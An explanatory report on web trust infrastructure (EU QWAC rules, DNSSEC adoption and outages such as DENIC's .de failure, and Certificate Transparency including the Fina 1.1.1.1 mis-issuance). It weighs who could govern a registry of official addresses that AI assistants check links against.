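The EU adopted the amendment in April 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1183, which is now in force. It requires browser makers to recognize QWACs and display the identity in them "in a user-friendly manner", but exempts small browser makers for their first five years. Nobody may impose further mandatory requirements on these certificates.

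Article 45a lets a browser maker act against a QWAC only if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach or a loss of integrity in particular certificates. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The browser maker takes its precautionary measure, such as blocking the certificates.
2. It notifies the Commission, the supervisory body, the CA and the certificates' holders in writing.
3. The supervisory body investigates.
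4. If the body doesn't withdraw the certificates' qualified status, it asks the browser maker to end the measure.

Google's case against Netlock would fit these conditions badly. Google cited failures and broken promises that added up over time, not a breach in any particular certificate. Under Article 45a, a browser maker with the same grounds would have to wait for something worse or persuade a regulator that the pattern was enough. An outside body would also examine the accusation against the CA, which Chrome's policy doesn't offer.

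How much this matters depends on whether 2-QWAC is used. Under 2-QWAC, a site keeps its ordinary certificate, which still has to come from a CA the browser trusts, and adds a separate identity certificate tied to it. Lindsay (2026), whose company sells QWACs, presents this in *Who killed the EV cert?* as a way to show a verified company name alongside a free Let's Encrypt certificate. A dishonest provider could still put Marlow Quay Bank's name on the lookalike domain, but it couldn't use its QWACs to intercept traffic to the bank's real site, because browsers wouldn't use them for encryption.

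The European Commission has accepted this arrangement. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025) sets the standard for QWACs in browsers and affirms in its introduction that browser makers remain free to secure web traffic as they think best. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, had asked in its position paper *eIDAS Implementing Act* (2025) that qualified providers not have to join browsers' root lists. It had also asked for separate treatment of the certificates that payment services use among themselves, and the regulation gives those their own standards.

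As of December 2026 the law is in force, and the standards will apply from January 6, 2027. Lindsay also gives January 2027 as the month from which browsers must support QWACs. The danger that critics described in 2023 has mostly receded, but the law hasn't eliminated it. The promise about browser makers' freedom is in the introduction to an implementing act, which the Commission can revise, while the ban on further requirements is in the regulation itself.

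The useful part of a QWAC for a link check is its list of domains. The list is in effect a signed statement that a particular legal entity operates marlowquay.example, from a provider that a public body supervises. But only organizations that buy a QWAC would have one.

### Who would decide for assistants

Assistants have several registries already, but no root program. The governance of those registries gives some idea of what to expect.

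The MCP Registry, which lists tools for AI assistants, belongs to an industry project. Anthropic created the underlying standard and in December 2025 gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund it set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block inside the nonprofit Linux Foundation. The project's maintainers run the registry, and publishing is free. They remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work, but warn users to expect little active checking. A publisher who thinks a removal was wrong can open a public complaint on the project's GitHub page. The maintainers don't judge a server's value before listing it, which is reasonable for a catalog whose entries nobody should trust without checking.

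Some proposals for naming AI agents have come from companies that sell domain names. Security researchers published a design for an Agent Name Service in May 2025, and GoDaddy, the largest seller of domain names, launched a version that November. GoDaddy's version ties each agent's name to a domain that the agent's operator controls. GoDaddy also issues nearly 6% of the web's certificates, so it could sell a firm its domain, issue the certificate that vouches for the domain, and list the agent that runs on it. A lapse at GoDaddy would then affect all three records.

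Merchant programs are the closest thing to a list of approved shops. When OpenAI launched purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged merchants a small fee on each completed sale. It said that product results were not sponsored, but when several merchants sold the same item, it ranked them partly by whether they had enabled its checkout. Perplexity's program, which started in 2024, was free, and Perplexity told merchants that supplying their product data would improve their chances of being recommended. In early 2026, OpenAI also began testing advertisements in ChatGPT and promised that they wouldn't influence answers.

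An AI company that kept the list by itself would face that conflict of interest directly. If two honest shops sell the same boots and one pays the assistant's maker a commission, the maker has a reason to approve that shop quickly and leave the other waiting with a warning beside its link. This could happen without anyone intending it if shops outside the commission program were put in a slower queue, and the waiting shop would have trouble proving that the delay was related to money. Google has a milder conflict as both a root program and a CA, because the Baseline Requirements bind its own CA and anyone can inspect the certificates it issues.

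A company that governs the list for its own assistant could act fast, because it sees what the assistant recommends and can drop a bad entry within minutes, without waiting for a vote. But it would also answer to governments wherever it does business, and a list of approved sites would give a state a convenient way to ask for the removal of a newspaper it dislikes. Mozilla and Google at least publish the policies of their root programs and discuss most removals in public.

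An industry body would reduce the weight of any one company's interests. In the CA/Browser Forum, competitors have been agreeing on stricter rules for over a decade. Its voting members are CAs and browser makers, however, so the millions of businesses whose sites depend on its decisions have no vote. Foundations such as the one behind MCP usually give board seats to the members that pay most. A body of AI companies and large retailers could set conditions, such as extensive legal paperwork, that a regional shop would find hard to meet, even though tests by Podqi and Netcraft found assistants weakest on small brands and regional banks.

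Regulators already keep registers for some trades. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority publishes a free register of the firms it has authorized, which lists credit unions on the same terms as the largest banks. A firm that the authority refuses can appeal to a tribunal, which is far more protection than a rejected CA gets from a root program. But most shops, charities and software projects are not on any such register, and each register covers only one country. Political pressure is also harder to detect when the state itself decides who is listed.

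Domain registries have the widest coverage. Every business with a website is already in one, for a modest yearly fee, and ICANN or a national authority oversees each registry. But most registries don't check who is buying a name, and they earn the same fee from a criminal as from a bank. Restricted endings such as .bank are the exception. Banks, insurers and their trade associations own the company that runs .bank, which gives it a strong interest in keeping impostors out but also lets established banks set the terms for newcomers. Courts have power over registries too, and US authorities regularly seize .com names through the American company that runs the ending.

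An assistant's maker could rely on several of these candidates, each for different sites. It could accept a financial regulator's register for banks, QWACs for European companies that have them, and the registry behind a restricted ending for names under it. Root programs judge perhaps a hundred CAs and leave the CAs to deal with individual websites. If the maker reviewed a million sites itself, at ten minutes each, it would need about 83 people working for a year, and would then have to repeat the work. Reviewing a few dozen organizations that vouch for sites is feasible.

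Such a maker could also trust each voucher only within its own field, which would avoid the web's original mistake of letting any authority vouch for any site. A British financial regulator could vouch only for British financial firms, so a corrupt or careless one couldn't vouch for a shop in Osaka. Small vouchers would then pass Google's test of value against risk more easily than small CAs do, because a voucher with a narrow field poses less risk. An ordinary regional shop would still need someone to vouch for it, and the registry for its domain ending is the only candidate that already has it on file.

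## Getting sites and software to adopt the scheme: DNSSEC

Domain registries already vouch for some of their customers through DNSSEC (Domain Name System Security Extensions), which adds digital signatures to records in the internet's directory of domain names. This helps only if a domain's holder has signed its records and the visitor's software checks the signatures. A registry of official addresses would likewise need organizations to enroll and assistants to check it.

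### How attackers forge a reply

A browser looks up a domain in the Domain Name System (DNS) by asking a resolver, a server that usually belongs to the user's internet provider or to a company such as Google or Cloudflare. The resolver gets the answer from the DNS servers responsible for the domain, keeps a copy for a while, and gives it to anyone else who asks.

DNS originally had no way to check who had sent a reply. A resolver put a number between 0 and 65,535 in each question and accepted the first reply that carried the same number. In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky showed that an attacker could make a resolver ask one question after another about a domain, and send a burst of forged replies with guessed numbers each time. With 100 guesses per question, the chance that one is correct is about 0.15%. Over 1,000 questions it grows to about 78%. If the domain is a bank's, one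 correct guess could send every customer of the internet provider running that resolver to the attacker's machine when they type the bank's real address.

Resolvers now also vary the network port that a reply has to match, which raises the number of combinations to about four billion. That makes blind guessing far harder, but an attacker who runs the Wi-Fi network or has diverted the traffic can read the question and doesn't have to guess.

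### One lookup from the root key down

A zone is the set of records that one organization maintains, such as the list of all names ending in .com or the records of a single bank. A zone usually has two pairs of keys. The zone-signing key signs the records, and the key-signing key signs only the zone's list of keys. The organization sends a fingerprint of the key-signing key to the parent zone, which publishes it in a DS record.

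Suppose a user wants login.marlowquay.example, the imaginary bank's login page. A resolver that checks signatures goes through these steps:

1. It starts with the root's key-signing key, which came with its software. It fetches the root's list of keys and checks that this key signed it. The list contains the root's zone-signing key.
2. In the root zone it finds the fingerprint of the key-signing key for .example, and checks the root's signature on it.
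3. It fetches the list of keys for .example, confirms that the key-signing key matches the fingerprint and signed the list, and takes the zone-signing key from it.
4. In the .example zone it finds the fingerprint of the bank's key-signing key and checks that signature.
5. It fetches the bank's list of keys and checks it in the same way.
6. It fetches the address record for login.marlowquay.example and checks the signature that the bank's zone-signing key made.

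If a check fails, the resolver returns an error and the page doesn't load. The user has no warning to click past.

If the bank has never signed its records, the .example servers send a signed statement that they hold no fingerprint for it, and the resolver accepts the unsigned answer. Without that statement, an attacker could strip the signatures from a signed domain and pass it off as unsigned.

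Only the registry for .example can vouch for the bank's key, so a careless registry for another domain ending can't affect it, whereas a careless certificate authority could.

DNSSEC signatures prove only that an address came from whoever controls the domain, so a criminal who controls marlowquay-login.example can sign its records too. In July 2026 ICANN opened its case for DNSSEC with typosquatting, the registration of misspelled names, although DNSSEC does nothing to prevent it.

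### Who signs and who checks

People often confuse two measures of DNSSEC adoption, validation and secure delegation. *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026), an article on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, puts validation at 36% and secure delegation at 7% in 2025. Validation is the share of users whose resolvers check signatures, and secure delegation is the share of domains whose parent zone holds a fingerprint of their key.

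The rate of DNSSEC checking varies by region. *Towards an Industry Best Practice for DS Automation* (Jantzen and Thomassen, 2025) gave rates of 54% for Oceania, 48% for Europe, 46% for Africa, 37% for the Americas and 32% for Asia. Since 2023 the rate had grown by 15 percentage points in Africa, but by only 4 in Asia and the Americas.

The share of domains signed with DNSSEC varies widely by ending. In July 2017, 0.80% of .com domains were signed, compared with 52.00% of .nl (the Netherlands) and 51.19% of .se (Sweden). By December 2022 the Dutch share was nearly 60%, according to *Majority of Dutch domains and internet users have DNSSEC security* by SIDN, the .nl registry. SIDN also reports shares above 50% for Sweden, Norway and the Czech Republic. The nearest recent figure for .com comes from the security firm Whisper Security, which found that 4.7% of 209 million domains with generic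 endings were signed. About three quarters of such domains end in .com.

Verisign (2026), the company that runs .com, reported that the number of fingerprints in parent zones grew by 795,410 between October 7, 2025 and February 28, 2026, a rate of about two million a year. If 7% of the world's roughly 380 million domains have one now, reaching half at that pace would take about 80 years.

The sites that most need DNSSEC do not always have it. CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn’t Need a Better Story* reports a check of 905 domains from twelve sectors, completed in August 2026. Government sites outside the United States, where a mandate applies, had the highest share of signed domains at 33.8%, compared with 25.3% in financial services and 20.4% among the largest cloud companies. Only three of 102 sports and outdoor brands (2.9%) had signed. Podqi found fake shops imitating brands like these in assistants'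 answers, so a link registry that waited for such brands to enroll might have the fewest entries where users need it most.

### The 2017 studies and what has changed

Chung, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal, End-to-End View of the DNSSEC Ecosystem*, followed about 150 million .com, .net and .org domains for 21 months. Between 0.6% and 1.0% of them published DNSSEC keys, and many of those had made mistakes:

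- 31% lacked records that a resolver needs for the check. Most of these had signed their records but had no fingerprint in the parent zone, so the signatures protected nobody.
- 39% used key-signing keys shorter than the recommended minimum.
- 70% never changed their key-signing key during the study.
- One key served more than 132,000 domains, so a thief who obtained it could have forged records for all of them.

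The team also tested 59,513 resolvers. Some 82% asked for the signatures, but only 12% of those checked them.

A company often buys its name from a registrar and pays somebody else to run its DNS servers. The DNS operator creates the keys, but the registrar has to pass the fingerprint to the registry, so the owner has to copy it from the operator's website to the registrar's. In a companion study of registrars, Chung, Levin and colleagues (2017) found that 40% of owners who used outside operators such as Cloudflare didn't finish the steps.

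Some site owners couldn't adopt DNSSEC because their registrars didn't support it. *Overcoming DNSSEC Islands of Security* (2025) reports that at one time only 11 of the 20 largest registrars did. Eight of them took customers' key fingerprints through a web form and three by insecure email, where an attacker could have forged a message to replace a customer's fingerprint with their own. Registrars have improved since, but some still accept a fingerprint without checking that it matches the domain's keys.

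Checking by resolvers has become much more common, but the 12% figure for 2017 is a share of resolvers and the 36% figure for 2025 is a share of users, so the two don't give a growth rate. Missing fingerprints remained a problem. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) reports a scan of more than 251 million domains. Of these, 15.2 million had some DNSSEC record, and 37.6% of those 15.2 million had no fingerprint in the parent zone.

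The main change is automation. The DNS operator now publishes the new fingerprint in the domain's own records, signed with the current key, and the registry or registrar collects it from there. Registries in Switzerland, the Czech Republic, Sweden, South Africa and several other countries already do this. In July 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, published Sheng and Thomassen's *Operational Recommendations for DNSSEC Delegation Signer (DS) Automation* as its recommended practice. It recommends that registries reject any update that would break the domain, and that they give new fingerprints a cache lifetime of 5 to 15 minutes for the first few days so that an owner can undo a mistake quickly.

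None of this reaches .com yet. Registries for generic endings need ICANN's approval, and .com alone has 159.4 million names, 42% of all domains.

### Why owners hold back

APNIC's *Bang for buck* (2018) attributed slow adoption to misaligned incentives. A domain owner who signs and an access provider that checks signatures each benefit only if the other does its part. At the time, the Dutch public sector had signed most of its domains, but Dutch banks had signed almost none of theirs, and only one in five Dutch access providers supported DNSSEC.

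A simple model shows how weak the owner's incentive can be. Let v be the share of a site's visitors whose resolvers check signatures. Let F be the average yearly loss from forged replies if nobody had protection, M the average yearly loss from signing mistakes if every resolver checked, and c the yearly cost of running DNSSEC. Signing protects only the share v, and a mistake cuts off only the same share, so signing pays if

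v × (F − M) > c.

Suppose an online shop earns €10,000 a day and has a 2% yearly chance of a signing mistake that takes it offline for a day. M is then €200. If the yearly chance of a successful forgery is 0.1% and the damage would be €50,000, F is €50. The bracket is negative, so signing loses money, and it loses more as more resolvers check. The forgery would have to be four times as likely for the shop to break even, not counting the cost of the work. These numbers are only illustrative, and F would be far higher for a bank or a dissident's email provider.

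HTTPS, the encrypted connection that certificates make possible, keeps F low for an ordinary site. A forged DNS reply may send the victim to the attacker's machine, but that machine has no valid certificate for the bank's name, so the browser shows a warning. This protection failed Iranian Gmail users in 2011 only because the attacker also held a DigiNotar certificate.

HTTPS doesn't fully protect against forged DNS replies, because an attacker can also send them to a certificate authority (CA) while it checks who controls a domain. Since March 2026, the CA/Browser Forum has required CAs to verify a domain's DNSSEC signatures, if it has any, during this check. The model leaves out this benefit of signing, which gives a domain's owner some protection even if no visitor's resolver checks the signatures.

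Registrars have little reason to help. Customers rarely ask for DNSSEC, and those who break their sites with it call the registrar's support line. Paul Vixie, who helped develop the system, says in SIDN's *New incentives for security standards DNSSEC and DANE* that many people in the industry resist it because it means more work for them.

Signing is also hard to make compulsory. Browser makers could require certificates to be recorded in public logs, a scheme called Certificate Transparency, but a resolver that refused unsigned domains would cut its users off from about 93% of all names.

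### Paying registrars to sign

The Swedish registry offered registrars a 2.5% discount on signed domains, with almost no effect. It then offered 5% for any domain signed by the end of the year, and the number of signed domains rose from 4,000 to 172,000 overnight, according to CircleID's *Slowly Cracking the DNSSEC Code at ICANN 43* (2012). By July 2017 it was 737,326. The Dutch registry ran a similar scheme. Its research arm, SIDN Labs (2016), called the scheme very successful but warned that money might matter more than quality.

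High adoption alone doesn't prove that the discounts caused it, because the Dutch and Swedish registries also helped write the standard and the software. Comparing large and small operators within each ending gives better evidence. *DNSSEC Operational Practices* (van Rijswijk-Deij, 2018) reports the share of domains each group had signed in July 2017. The large operators together ran about 80% of an ending's domains.

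| Ending | Discount | Large operators | Small operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| .nl | Yes | 62.85% | 8.53% |
| .se | Yes | 62.75% | 4.80% |
| .com | No | 0.76% | 0.96% |

A discount of a few percent on a cheap domain matters only to a company with hundreds of thousands of domains. Few small operators signed their domains, although they worked with the same registry and heard the same arguments. Fourteen operators accounted for over 80% of the signed .nl domains, and three accounted for over 80% in Sweden.

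The operators often did only what the discount paid for. They should have replaced zone-signing keys regularly, but large operators did so for only 8.19% of their signed .nl domains, compared with 39.36% for small operators. When the same companies signed domains under .com, .net and .org, where nobody paid them to, they left out the fingerprint about half the time.

The Dutch registry now pays only for domains that use secure, modern signature methods, according to SIDN Labs' *DNSSEC metrics*. But the share of signed .nl domains grew by only one or two percentage points a year in the four years before December 2022.

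### When a registry signs badly

A resolver that checks signatures can't distinguish a mistake from an attack, so a registry's mistake has the same effect as blocking its customers' domains. This happened on May 5, 2026, to Germany's .de, which had about 17.9 million domains.

DENIC, the German registry, was doing a routine replacement of a zone-signing key. It kept its keys in three tamper-resistant devices in two data centers. DENIC's *Final Report* explains that the software should have made one key pair and copied it to all three devices. Instead, a fault in DENIC's own code created a different pair in each device, all with the same identification number. DENIC published only one of the three public keys, so resolvers could verify only about a third of the signatures.

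DENIC hadn't noticed the fault beforehand because its test system had only one device, and the code worked with one device. Its monitoring tools detected the bad signatures after publication, but nobody acted on the alerts in time.

Access to .de domains was disrupted for about three hours. Domains that had never used DNSSEC failed too, because a resolver needs the registry's signed statement that an unsigned domain has no fingerprint, and many of those statements carried bad signatures. IANIX's *de DNSSEC Outage* (2026) lists amazon.de and spiegel.de among these unsigned domains, and notes that DENIC's status page wrongly said during the outage that only signed domains were affected. The shop in the model above therefore can't avoid M entirely by not signing.

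Cloudflare's resolver reduced the effects of the outage by serving stored answers that had expired. At 22:17 UTC, almost three hours after the outage began, the company turned off signature checks for .de. Neuteboom, Elmerot and Worsley, who work for Cloudflare, defend the decision in *When DNSSEC goes wrong*, arguing that everyone knew of the failure and no user would prefer an error to an unchecked answer. They concede that it left .de names open to forgery while the checks were off.

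Germany was not the first. CircleID's *The Case for Longitudinal DNSSEC Data* recounts earlier cases:

- In 2012 Comcast's customers couldn't reach NASA.gov after a bad key change.
- In 2021 Slack's third attempt to sign its domain cut off some of its users for 24 hours.
- In May 2023 New Zealand's .nz failed for about thirteen hours. The registry had lengthened the time that resolvers keep fingerprints from one hour to one day, but changed its key on the old schedule.
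- In January 2024 Russia's .ru was down for several hours because of faulty key software.

A volunteer-maintained list of DNSSEC failures goes back to 2009 and has several hundred entries. Critics take this record as a reason not to adopt DNSSEC. Murphy (2026), in *DNSSEC claims another registry victim*, called the German failure the latest in a series. The CircleID author who surveyed the twelve sectors is more favorable to DNSSEC but describes it as a permanent maintenance commitment whose riskiest step depends on another company's timing.

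Advocates answer that people can misconfigure any technology. Neuteboom and colleagues add that .de would also have gone offline if its servers had failed. APNIC's article compares DNSSEC today with certificates before Let's Encrypt, when owners renewed them by hand and often got it wrong. The comparison is fair for owners' mistakes, which automation should reduce, but it doesn't address a registry's mistakes, and the German fault was in an automated system. *DNSSEC Ops*, a 2025 survey of registries by the DNS software maker NLnet Labs, suggests such systems can be fragile. One operator reported, "We don’t know what’s happening until it breaks."

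### Changing the root key

The root's key-signing key is the trust anchor for the entire system. If a resolver has the wrong key, every check fails and its users cannot look up any name, signed or unsigned. ICANN has therefore replaced the key only twice since signing the root in 2010.

ICANN planned to change the root key for the first time in October 2017. A few months earlier, some resolvers had begun automatically reporting which keys they held, and the reports made little sense. Some listed keys that had never existed for the root, and others listed the new key one day and only the old one the next. Wessels and Arends recall in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* that ICANN waited a year to find out why. It changed the key on October 11, 2018, with only minor trouble.

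The second change took much longer. An ICANN timeline presented at NOG.fi, a Finnish network operators' group, shows that ICANN had planned it for 2021. The pandemic kept key-ceremony volunteers from traveling. ICANN made a new key in 2023 but abandoned it because the hardware that held it was nearing the end of its life. The next key, from 2024, appeared in the root zone on January 11, 2025, alongside the old one. Resolvers that update themselves began to trust it 30 days later, leaving operators about 20 months to find any that hadn't. By July 2026, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their keys had the new one.

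ICANN began using the new key on October 11, 2026, and nearly everyone's connection kept working. *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, from the German newsletter Domain Brief, lists two reports of breakage. An administrator of Zimbra, an email system, wrote that servers running Ubuntu 22.04 or older could no longer look up signed domains, and that mail was piling up. The owner of an ASUS router found that its built-in software had only the old key, so lookups failed whenever signature checking was on.

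On October 15 ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned and that it was looking into reports of affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese registry JPRS. ICANN will revoke the old key on January 11, 2027. It also plans to create a key that uses a different algorithm in 2027 and retire the current algorithm in 2029, so device makers will soon have to handle another change.

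### Enrollment in a registry of official addresses

An assistant can check a link against such a registry only if the organization has enrolled and the assistant's maker has built in the check. If people visited all domains equally often, and signed domains and checking resolvers were spread at random, DNSSEC would protect about 2.5% of visits (7% of domains signed × 36% of visits checked). The true share is probably higher, because 18% of the thousand most popular domains have signed. But a link registry with the same adoption would leave the links in most answers unchecked.

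Getting checking adopted should be easier for AI assistants than it was for DNSSEC. Thousands of internet providers each had to turn on DNSSEC checking, and the large gains in use came when single companies did so, as Comcast had by January 2012 and Google did in March 2013. A few companies make the assistants that most people use, and one decision at OpenAI would cover everyone who uses ChatGPT.

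Enrollment would still be hard, but owners would have more to gain than they did from DNSSEC. HTTPS already blocks most of the forged replies that DNSSEC guards against, but it doesn't stop a lookalike shop with its own certificate. An enrolled shop might also get customers whom an assistant would otherwise have sent elsewhere, a more visible benefit than any DNSSEC offered. The Swedish and Dutch results suggest starting with companies that manage domains in bulk, such as registrars, web hosts and shop platforms, and letting them enroll customers by default. Any payment should depend on entries staying correct, because a discount for each entry would reward registrars for adding entries whether or not they were correct.

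A regional shop that runs its own site would probably be among the last to join, as small operators were in the Netherlands. The check therefore needs a result for organizations that haven't enrolled. If Marlow Quay Bank has declared its domains, an assistant can reject marlowquay-login.example as the bank's login page. But if a local credit union hasn't declared any, the check doesn't show whether a link is really the credit union's, and a warning would nearly always be a false alarm.

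DNSSEC makes the same distinction with its signed statement about missing fingerprints, and a fault in that part took down amazon.de. If assistants refused a link whenever they couldn't get a valid "not enrolled" answer, a fault at the registry would block links to shops that had never joined. An assistant's maker could limit the damage by keeping the last good copy of the registry, as Cloudflare's resolver kept old answers. The registry could also test each update against the published key before releasing it. DENIC planned a partial test of this kind only after the outage.

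The registry will also eventually have to replace its own signing key. An assistant that runs on its maker's servers can get the new key within minutes. A shopping agent inside a television or a car may, like the ASUS router, have only the key it shipped with, and its owner is unlikely to know that the key exists.

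## Recording every entry in public: Certificate Transparency

A registry with a valid signing key can still list the wrong domain for a bank, and the bank can't object to an entry it has never seen. Website owners had the same problem in 2011, when nobody outside the certificate authority DigiNotar could look up which certificates it had issued.

Google engineers responded by designing Certificate Transparency (CT), which puts certificates into public logs that anyone can search. The first log opened in March 2013, according to the project's timeline. CT doesn't stop a certificate authority (CA) from issuing a false certificate. A log records what a recognized CA sends it without checking whether the domain's holder agreed, but the holder can then find the certificate and complain.

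### How a certificate gets into a log

Suppose Marlow Quay Bank, the imaginary bank, orders a new certificate for login.marlowquay.example.

1. The CA prepares a precertificate, which has the same contents as the final certificate but which browsers won't accept. It sends this to several logs.
2. Each log replies with a signed certificate timestamp, a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period, typically up to 24 hours.
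3. The CA puts the timestamps into the final certificate, signs it and gives it to the bank.
4. When a customer opens the login page, the browser checks the timestamps. If there are too few, it shows an error instead of the page.
5. Services called monitors keep copying new entries from the logs and search them for their subscribers' domains. If the bank subscribes, it gets an alert.

An intruder who takes over another CA can still make a false certificate for the bank's login page, but browsers reject it unless he logs it, and the bank can see it if he does.

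*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) found that all five browsers it examined enforce CT. Chrome, Firefox and Safari require two timestamps, or three if the certificate lasts more than 180 days. Chrome's timestamps must come from at least two different log operators, according to Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency*.

### Proving that an entry is in the log

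CT logs use a Merkle tree, which is built from hashes, to show that the log's operator hasn't quietly altered or deleted an entry. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a piece of data. Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different pieces of data with the same hash.

For example, in a log with eight entries, numbered 0 to 7, the log's software hashes each entry to get h0 to h7. It then hashes neighbors together to get h01, h23, h45 and h67, where h45 is the hash of h4 and h5 together. Hashing these in pairs gives h0123 and h4567, and hashing those two gives a single root. The log's operator signs the root together with the number of entries.

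To prove that entry 5 is in the log, the log's server sends only three hashes: h4, h67 and h0123. The person checking does the rest:

1. Hash the certificate itself to get h5.
2. Combine h4 and h5 to get h45.
3. Combine h45 and h67 to get h4567.
4. Combine h0123 and h4567, and compare the result with the signed root.

A different certificate would give a different h5 and therefore a different root. The server can't fix this by sending other hashes, because it can't feasibly find any that produce the right root.

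Each time the log doubles in size, the proof needs one more hash. A log of eight entries (2³) needs three hashes, and a log of a billion (slightly fewer than 2³⁰) needs about 30, which take up less than a kilobyte. The rule also works for sizes that aren't powers of two. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, 2012), an early draft of the standard, defines the split as the largest power of two below the list's length, so seven entries become a group of four and a group of three.

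### Proving that a log only grows

Suppose a monitor saved the signed root when the log had six entries. That root was the hash of h0123 and h45. The log now has eight entries and a new root, and the monitor needs to check whether the first six are unchanged.

The log's server sends h0123, h45 and h67. The monitor combines h0123 with h45 and gets the old root. It then combines h45 with h67 to get h4567, and h0123 with h4567 to get the new root. Since the same h0123 and h45 produce both roots, the first six entries must be the same in both versions. If the operator had altered entry 2 between the two versions, h0123 would have changed, and no single value of it would produce both roots.

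This works only for someone who kept the old root. If nobody had a record of earlier roots, an operator could tamper with an entry and recalculate the whole tree undetected, as Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* points out.

### Logs that show different things to different people

A dishonest operator could keep two trees, showing browsers and the people attacked one with a false certificate for Marlow Quay and showing monitors one without it. Each tree could grow correctly for years and so pass its own audience's growth checks. Browsers and monitors would discover this only by comparing roots, which engineers call gossip. The monitoring project Edgecombe was already comparing roots in 2018, and its published results showed no log with inconsistent versions.

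An operator could also sign a timestamp and never add the certificate to the log. A browser could catch this by requesting a proof of inclusion, but the request would reveal to the log's operator which site the user was visiting. Treitz found no browser that requests these proofs. Google instead runs a service that collects timestamps from some Chrome users who have opted in and checks that the logs added the certificates.

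Treitz used software that searches mathematical models of security protocols for attacks. In his analysis, CT by itself reliably identifies who was responsible for a false certificate only if the log is honest. Google's extra check can remove that condition. Gossip can't, because comparing roots can show that everyone has the same log but not that a promised certificate is missing from it. Requiring two log operators makes an attack harder, since an intruder would need two dishonest logs as well as a CA.

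### Why browser makers could require it

CT reached nearly every website within a few years of becoming a standard because a handful of browser makers could require it for most of the world's users. DNSSEC, by contrast, needed separate decisions by domain owners and access providers. CAs did the work for CT, so a bank that renewed its certificate got one with timestamps in it, perhaps without anyone at the bank knowing. Browsers would have rejected certificates from any CA that refused to take part.

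Browser makers still had to phase in CT, because requiring it of all websites at once would have broken large numbers of them (Sleevi, Muminović and colleagues, 2019, *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?*). Chrome and Apple began enforcing it widely in 2018. From June of that year, the main logs grew by about 7.8 million records a day, up from about 4.7 million.

The browsers now depend on very few log operators. Treitz counted seven that Chrome and Firefox accept and eight that Safari accepts. Until 2022, Chrome required one timestamp to come from a log run by Google, so a problem at Google could have stopped CAs everywhere from issuing usable certificates. Hardenize's *Chrome removes one Google log requirement from CT policy* welcomed the rule's removal but said that the system needed more operators to become resilient in practice.

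### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

A false certificate can sit in public logs for a long time before anyone acts, as a case involving the Croatian CA Fina showed in 2025. Cloudflare runs a DNS service at the numerical address 1.1.1.1. A device can't look up a name until it has reached a DNS service, so it often connects by number. The service's certificate therefore has to contain that number.

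Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Fina issued the first on February 18, 2024, and revoked it 33 minutes later. It issued the last on August 26, 2025. It revoked some within minutes and left others valid for weeks or months. On July 18, 2025, it revoked one certificate, issued another four minutes later, revoked that, and then issued a third with the same wrong address. The third certificate stayed valid until September.

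Only one of the four big root programs, Microsoft's, trusted Fina, so an attacker would have needed a victim whose software relied on Microsoft's list. The attacker would also have needed the private key for one of the certificates and a way to intercept the victim's traffic. Fina said the keys never left its own systems and that it had destroyed them. Cloudflare couldn't confirm this but found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

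Fina had put the certificates into public logs, but Cloudflare missed them, even though it operates logs itself and runs a monitor that alerts its customers to suspicious certificates. Cloudflare acknowledged that its alerts didn't cover certificates for numerical addresses, that it had too many names for staff to review every new certificate by hand, and that it hadn't built good enough filters. It also hadn't switched the alerts on for all its domains because they were so noisy.

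Outsiders noticed the certificates instead, and one posted about them on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, on September 1, 2025. Cloudflare then received two reports through its channel for security researchers and misjudged both. On September 3 its engineers saw a message on a public mailing list and declared an incident about an hour later. Microsoft began blocking the certificates that evening, and Fina revoked the remaining ones the next morning.

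On the same day, Zhang (2025) set out the evidence in *Incident Report* on Mozilla's public forum. Other readers searched the logs and quickly found that Fina had also issued a certificate for 2.2.2.2, an address that belongs to Oracle, and others for private network addresses, names with no ending, and names with spaces.

Fina's own account, Perincic's *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, reports that staff typed in the wrong addresses while testing the live system. Fina's rules had allowed such test certificates since 2019. Its internal checks sampled customers' certificates but not test ones, and it had no software to check certificates for errors before issuing them. Fina added that software in December 2025 and had an extra outside audit in January 2026.

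Cloudflare called the discovery lucky. Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most programs that use DNS services don't, so those programs would have accepted an unlogged certificate for 1.1.1.1. Fina also told Mozilla's forum that it had not logged 33 valid certificates for payment services.

Unmitigated Risk notes that Fina had only about 201 unexpired certificates at the time. The blog also warns that an attacker can search public logs for the most careless CA that browsers or operating systems still trust.

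### How much the monitors miss

Few website owners could search the logs themselves. Li, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild*, calculated that someone running a monitor in 2018 had to download at least 28 gigabytes a day. Most owners therefore rely on a monitoring service, which may not find every certificate.

Li and colleagues asked five services for all valid certificates of the thousand most popular websites. Nobody has a complete list to compare with, so they pooled the five sets of results and counted what each service had left out. The best, Censys, missed 12.6% of the pool, and the worst, Google's, missed 52.3%. The services missed a much smaller share in a second test of 5,000 less popular sites. Censys missed 1% or less in every group of sites, and Google's service missed between 6.7% and 22.2%.

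Andrew Ayer, who founded the monitoring company SSLMate, disputed the team's findings in Kimura's 2023 forum thread *Reliability of Monitors*. The team had reported that his service missed 47.1% of the popular sites' certificates. Ayer said they had read only the first page of multi-page results and had counted certificates that no browser would accept. He said they couldn't name any properly logged certificate that his service had actually missed.

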